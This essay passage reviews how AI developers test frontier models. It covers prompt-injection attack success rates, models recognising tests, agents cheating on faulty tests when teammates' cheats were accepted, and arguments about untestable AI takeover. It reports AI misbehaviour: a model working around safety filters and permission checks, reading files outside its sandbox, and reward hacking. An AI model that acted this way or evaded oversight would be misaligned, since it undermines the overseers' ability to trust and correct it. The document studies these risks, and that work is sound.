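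Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them, the company assesses risk using automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous work, attempts by outside experts to provoke harmful behaviour, and assessments by other organisations. Researchers also examine the model's internal activity and monitor its use within the company. The card contains no mathematical proof about the model's goals.

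People then have to decide what the results mean, and they don't always agree. Two chemistry experts thought the model helped about as much as a knowledgeable specialist would, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Anthropic could not confidently say whether the model had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the safeguards as if it had. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards, complained about the next card that the company gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". He accepts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that most of the resulting decisions are good, but he wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold. Certification by proof would at least require someone to write down beforehand the specification the model had to meet.

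Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, one with harmful goals. This is the nearest equivalent to the institute's main fear. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents in tests of hacking ability. It had also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. In those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

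### One test with two attackers

The September card also describes tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material an AI agent will read. An email might contain hidden text telling the agent to forward private messages to a stranger. If a user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent may obey the text.

Gray Swan, a security company, tested Fable 5.1 in 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks from public competitions. An attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0 per cent chance with 15. For the previous model, Fable 5, the figures were 0.6 and 6.5 per cent. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate for 15 attempts was 9.2 per cent.

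Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Gray Swan therefore also used an attacking program that improves with practice. The company trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios, or 8,000 attempts per model. Later it built a stronger attacker, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering:

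| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 appeared more than three times as safe as Fable 5 against the original attacker, but it did slightly worse than Fable 5 against the stronger attacker in the same scenarios. The original result correctly measured how Opus 5 handled the first attacker but predicted very poorly how it would handle a better one.

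All the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Opus 4.8, to which a filter sends requests that might involve hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the filter had already removed the requests it flagged, so we can't tell how Fable 5.1 would have handled those. The test also found a fault in the combination of filter and models. A proof about Fable 5.1 alone would not have covered that fault, just as the seL4 proof did not cover a part of the processor that the kernel never read.

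The figure of 57 per cent does not predict what will happen to users, because the attacker had practised on the test scenarios, and real attackers rarely know their target so well or get 200 attempts unnoticed. Products also include the extra protection, which checks incoming material for hidden instructions. Prompt injection also involves outsiders misusing an AI, and has little to do with the AI's own goals. But the result shows how much a good score can depend on which attacks the testers think to try.

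### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested, whereas a multiplier gives the same answer whether or not an engineer is testing it. Anthropic tries to measure how often its models recognise tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the idea of being tested to a concrete choice the model made.

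By this measure, Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised a test in 43 per cent of transcripts, according to cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures for earlier models were 36 per cent (Opus 5.5), 35 per cent (Mythos 5.1) and 32 per cent (Opus 5). The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* gives about 29 per cent for the older Claude Mythos Preview. That figure isn't directly comparable because it counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

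Models do not always mention their suspicions. Anthropic reported this of Claude Mythos 5, so anyone who reads only the model's written reasoning will miss some cases. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company wants to audit models without relying solely on reading their reasoning.

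It is much less clear what changes when a model recognises a test. Anthropic asks Claude in its guidelines to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects". For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that the company gives almost no indication of how large the effect is, or even whether the model behaves better or worse. A high score might reflect only a change in how the model words a refusal.

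The size of the problem depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 43 per cent of each kind of test, the testers will measure a rate of 0.57 per cent, an error of less than a factor of two, which is tolerable for most purposes. But if it recognises every test that offers a chance to do serious harm, they will see no serious harm.

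There is some reason to worry about the second possibility. Most of the cases in which Mythos Preview clearly said it was being tested were extreme scenarios, such as one where the testers told it that a misaligned AI had stolen it, or scenarios designed to look like tests. Nothing like the extreme scenarios has happened, so they are hard to make convincing. Yudkowsky's imagined AI, which pretends to be Friendly until it is strong enough to stop pretending, would need to tell a test from a real opportunity, and current models have part of that ability. Nobody has shown that they have a motive to pretend. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

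### Agents that cheat in company

A model can also behave differently because its circumstances have changed, even if it doesn't suspect a test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured one such change in 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, and registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent might write code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

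When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings.

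These figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used for the first 14 experiments. Results for other models varied widely. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Anyone who tested Luna only on its own would have badly misjudged how it behaved in a team. If 16 such agents work together and each has an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 69 per cent. If the automatic check accepts that cheat, most of the agents who see it may cheat too. Small details of the instructions also mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated.

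Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, but when it was labelled "accepted", 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning.

In the study's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the study does not show that their goals had changed permanently. Vaid thinks the agents may have taken the label as permission, or may just have copied a method that worked. Cheating on a programming test is also very different from trying to escape human control.

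The result supports the premise that an AI can behave well in one situation and very differently in another. But Vaid discovered this by running more tests, much as the Pentagon in the tank story exposed the classifier's failure by trying its own photographs. Developers can now safely test teams of programming agents before release, as Vaid recommends, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns situations that nobody can safely try in advance.

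### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Developers also need tests that are hard enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, report that this figure is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models.

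If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, and has two experts attempt each one to measure how long it takes. That requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. To keep up a year later, the evaluator would need tasks ten times as long, which would require 32,000 hours.

The measurements also become less precise when few tasks are long enough. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly depends on how the human timings are treated, but that a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons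 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so that a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 hours or 62.

Some safety tests are becoming less useful for distinguishing between models. With its safeguards reduced, Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on two simulated campaigns to manipulate the public. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold and its targets were simulated people.

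AI might help design harder tests, but it isn't yet good at this. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are weaker at this sort of judgement than at tasks with answers that a computer can check. People therefore still have to write the tests, though this weakness is mildly reassuring about takeoff, since research needs judgement too.

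For takeoff, the most important measurement is how much AI speeds up AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the pace of the company's own progress for a sustained period, and in September the company concluded that it had not seen this. Two months later METR published an outside assessment, which Mowshowitz summarises as estimating a speedup of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. He objected when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

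Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret what they had seen. Fermi knew which layer of his pile would bring it to the critical point, but nobody can say what degree of acceleration, if any, would make AI progress run away.

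### Learning from each release

Testing has still been useful. Companies do something like what Hanson suggested in 2008: they test each model, release it, watch what goes wrong and correct the next one. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of the competition attacks fell from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its behavioural audit. Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than Opus 5, a decline that the audit also revealed.

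People also correct the tests. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier runs had used the wrong settings, and Anthropic published the corrected figures. Less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the model's system card saying that it had updated some of its alignment tests, along with results from the new versions. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic reported the incident, which it rated as minor, and people could learn from it only because the model could still be corrected.

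The rapid takeoff that Yudkowsky expected has not occurred, and companies can still restrict, retrain or replace their models. Developers have had several years to study systems that are better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. Researchers have learned a great deal from these systems that nobody could have worked out in 2001, including that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

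The record of frontier models shows that people can make AI systems useful, and better behaved from one generation to the next, without proving anything about the systems' goals. This does not contradict Muehlhauser's claim that a design without a proof was certain to fail, because he was talking about superintelligence.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, restated the old argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the development of AI into the time before an AI is powerful enough to overcome humanity and the time after. Researchers have to develop and test every safety method in the first period, but it has to work in the second, under conditions where nobody has tested it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth and can't retrieve if something breaks.

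The book calls for an international halt rather than a proof of Friendliness. It argues that no available method is good enough, because developers grow modern AI by training it and understand little of what results. This argument applies to proofs too, since a proof about a superintelligence would depend on assumptions that people could check only beforehand.

This argument is difficult to test with current models, because all the evidence from them comes from before the change that the argument concerns. The experiments with the stronger attacker and with Vaid's teams show that good results can fail to carry over to a new situation, sometimes by a large margin, but they don't show that this particular change will cause such a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved just as well in a team as alone, so some good behaviour does carry over.

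The record of successful releases has the same weakness. Suppose a company has released 20 models without a catastrophe. If the first model that nobody can correct is of the same kind as those 20, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 14 per cent, which is far too high for a risk of this sort. If a model behaves differently once nobody can correct it, the 14 per cent limit does not apply.

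The value of the testing record therefore depends on whether AI gains power gradually or suddenly, the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. More testing of current models can show how fast their abilities are growing and whether they keep behaving well as people give them more freedom, but not how a model will behave when it no longer needs anyone's permission.

Engineers sometimes succeed in conditions they cannot rehearse. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, with Viking 1 in 1976, worked even though the engineers had never tested the lander there. They had tested its parts on Earth and understood the physics well enough to calculate much of the rest. Researchers can now read some of an AI model's internal activity, including signs that it classifies its situation as a likely test, but they have no theory for calculating from this activity what the model would do if it had far more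 power.
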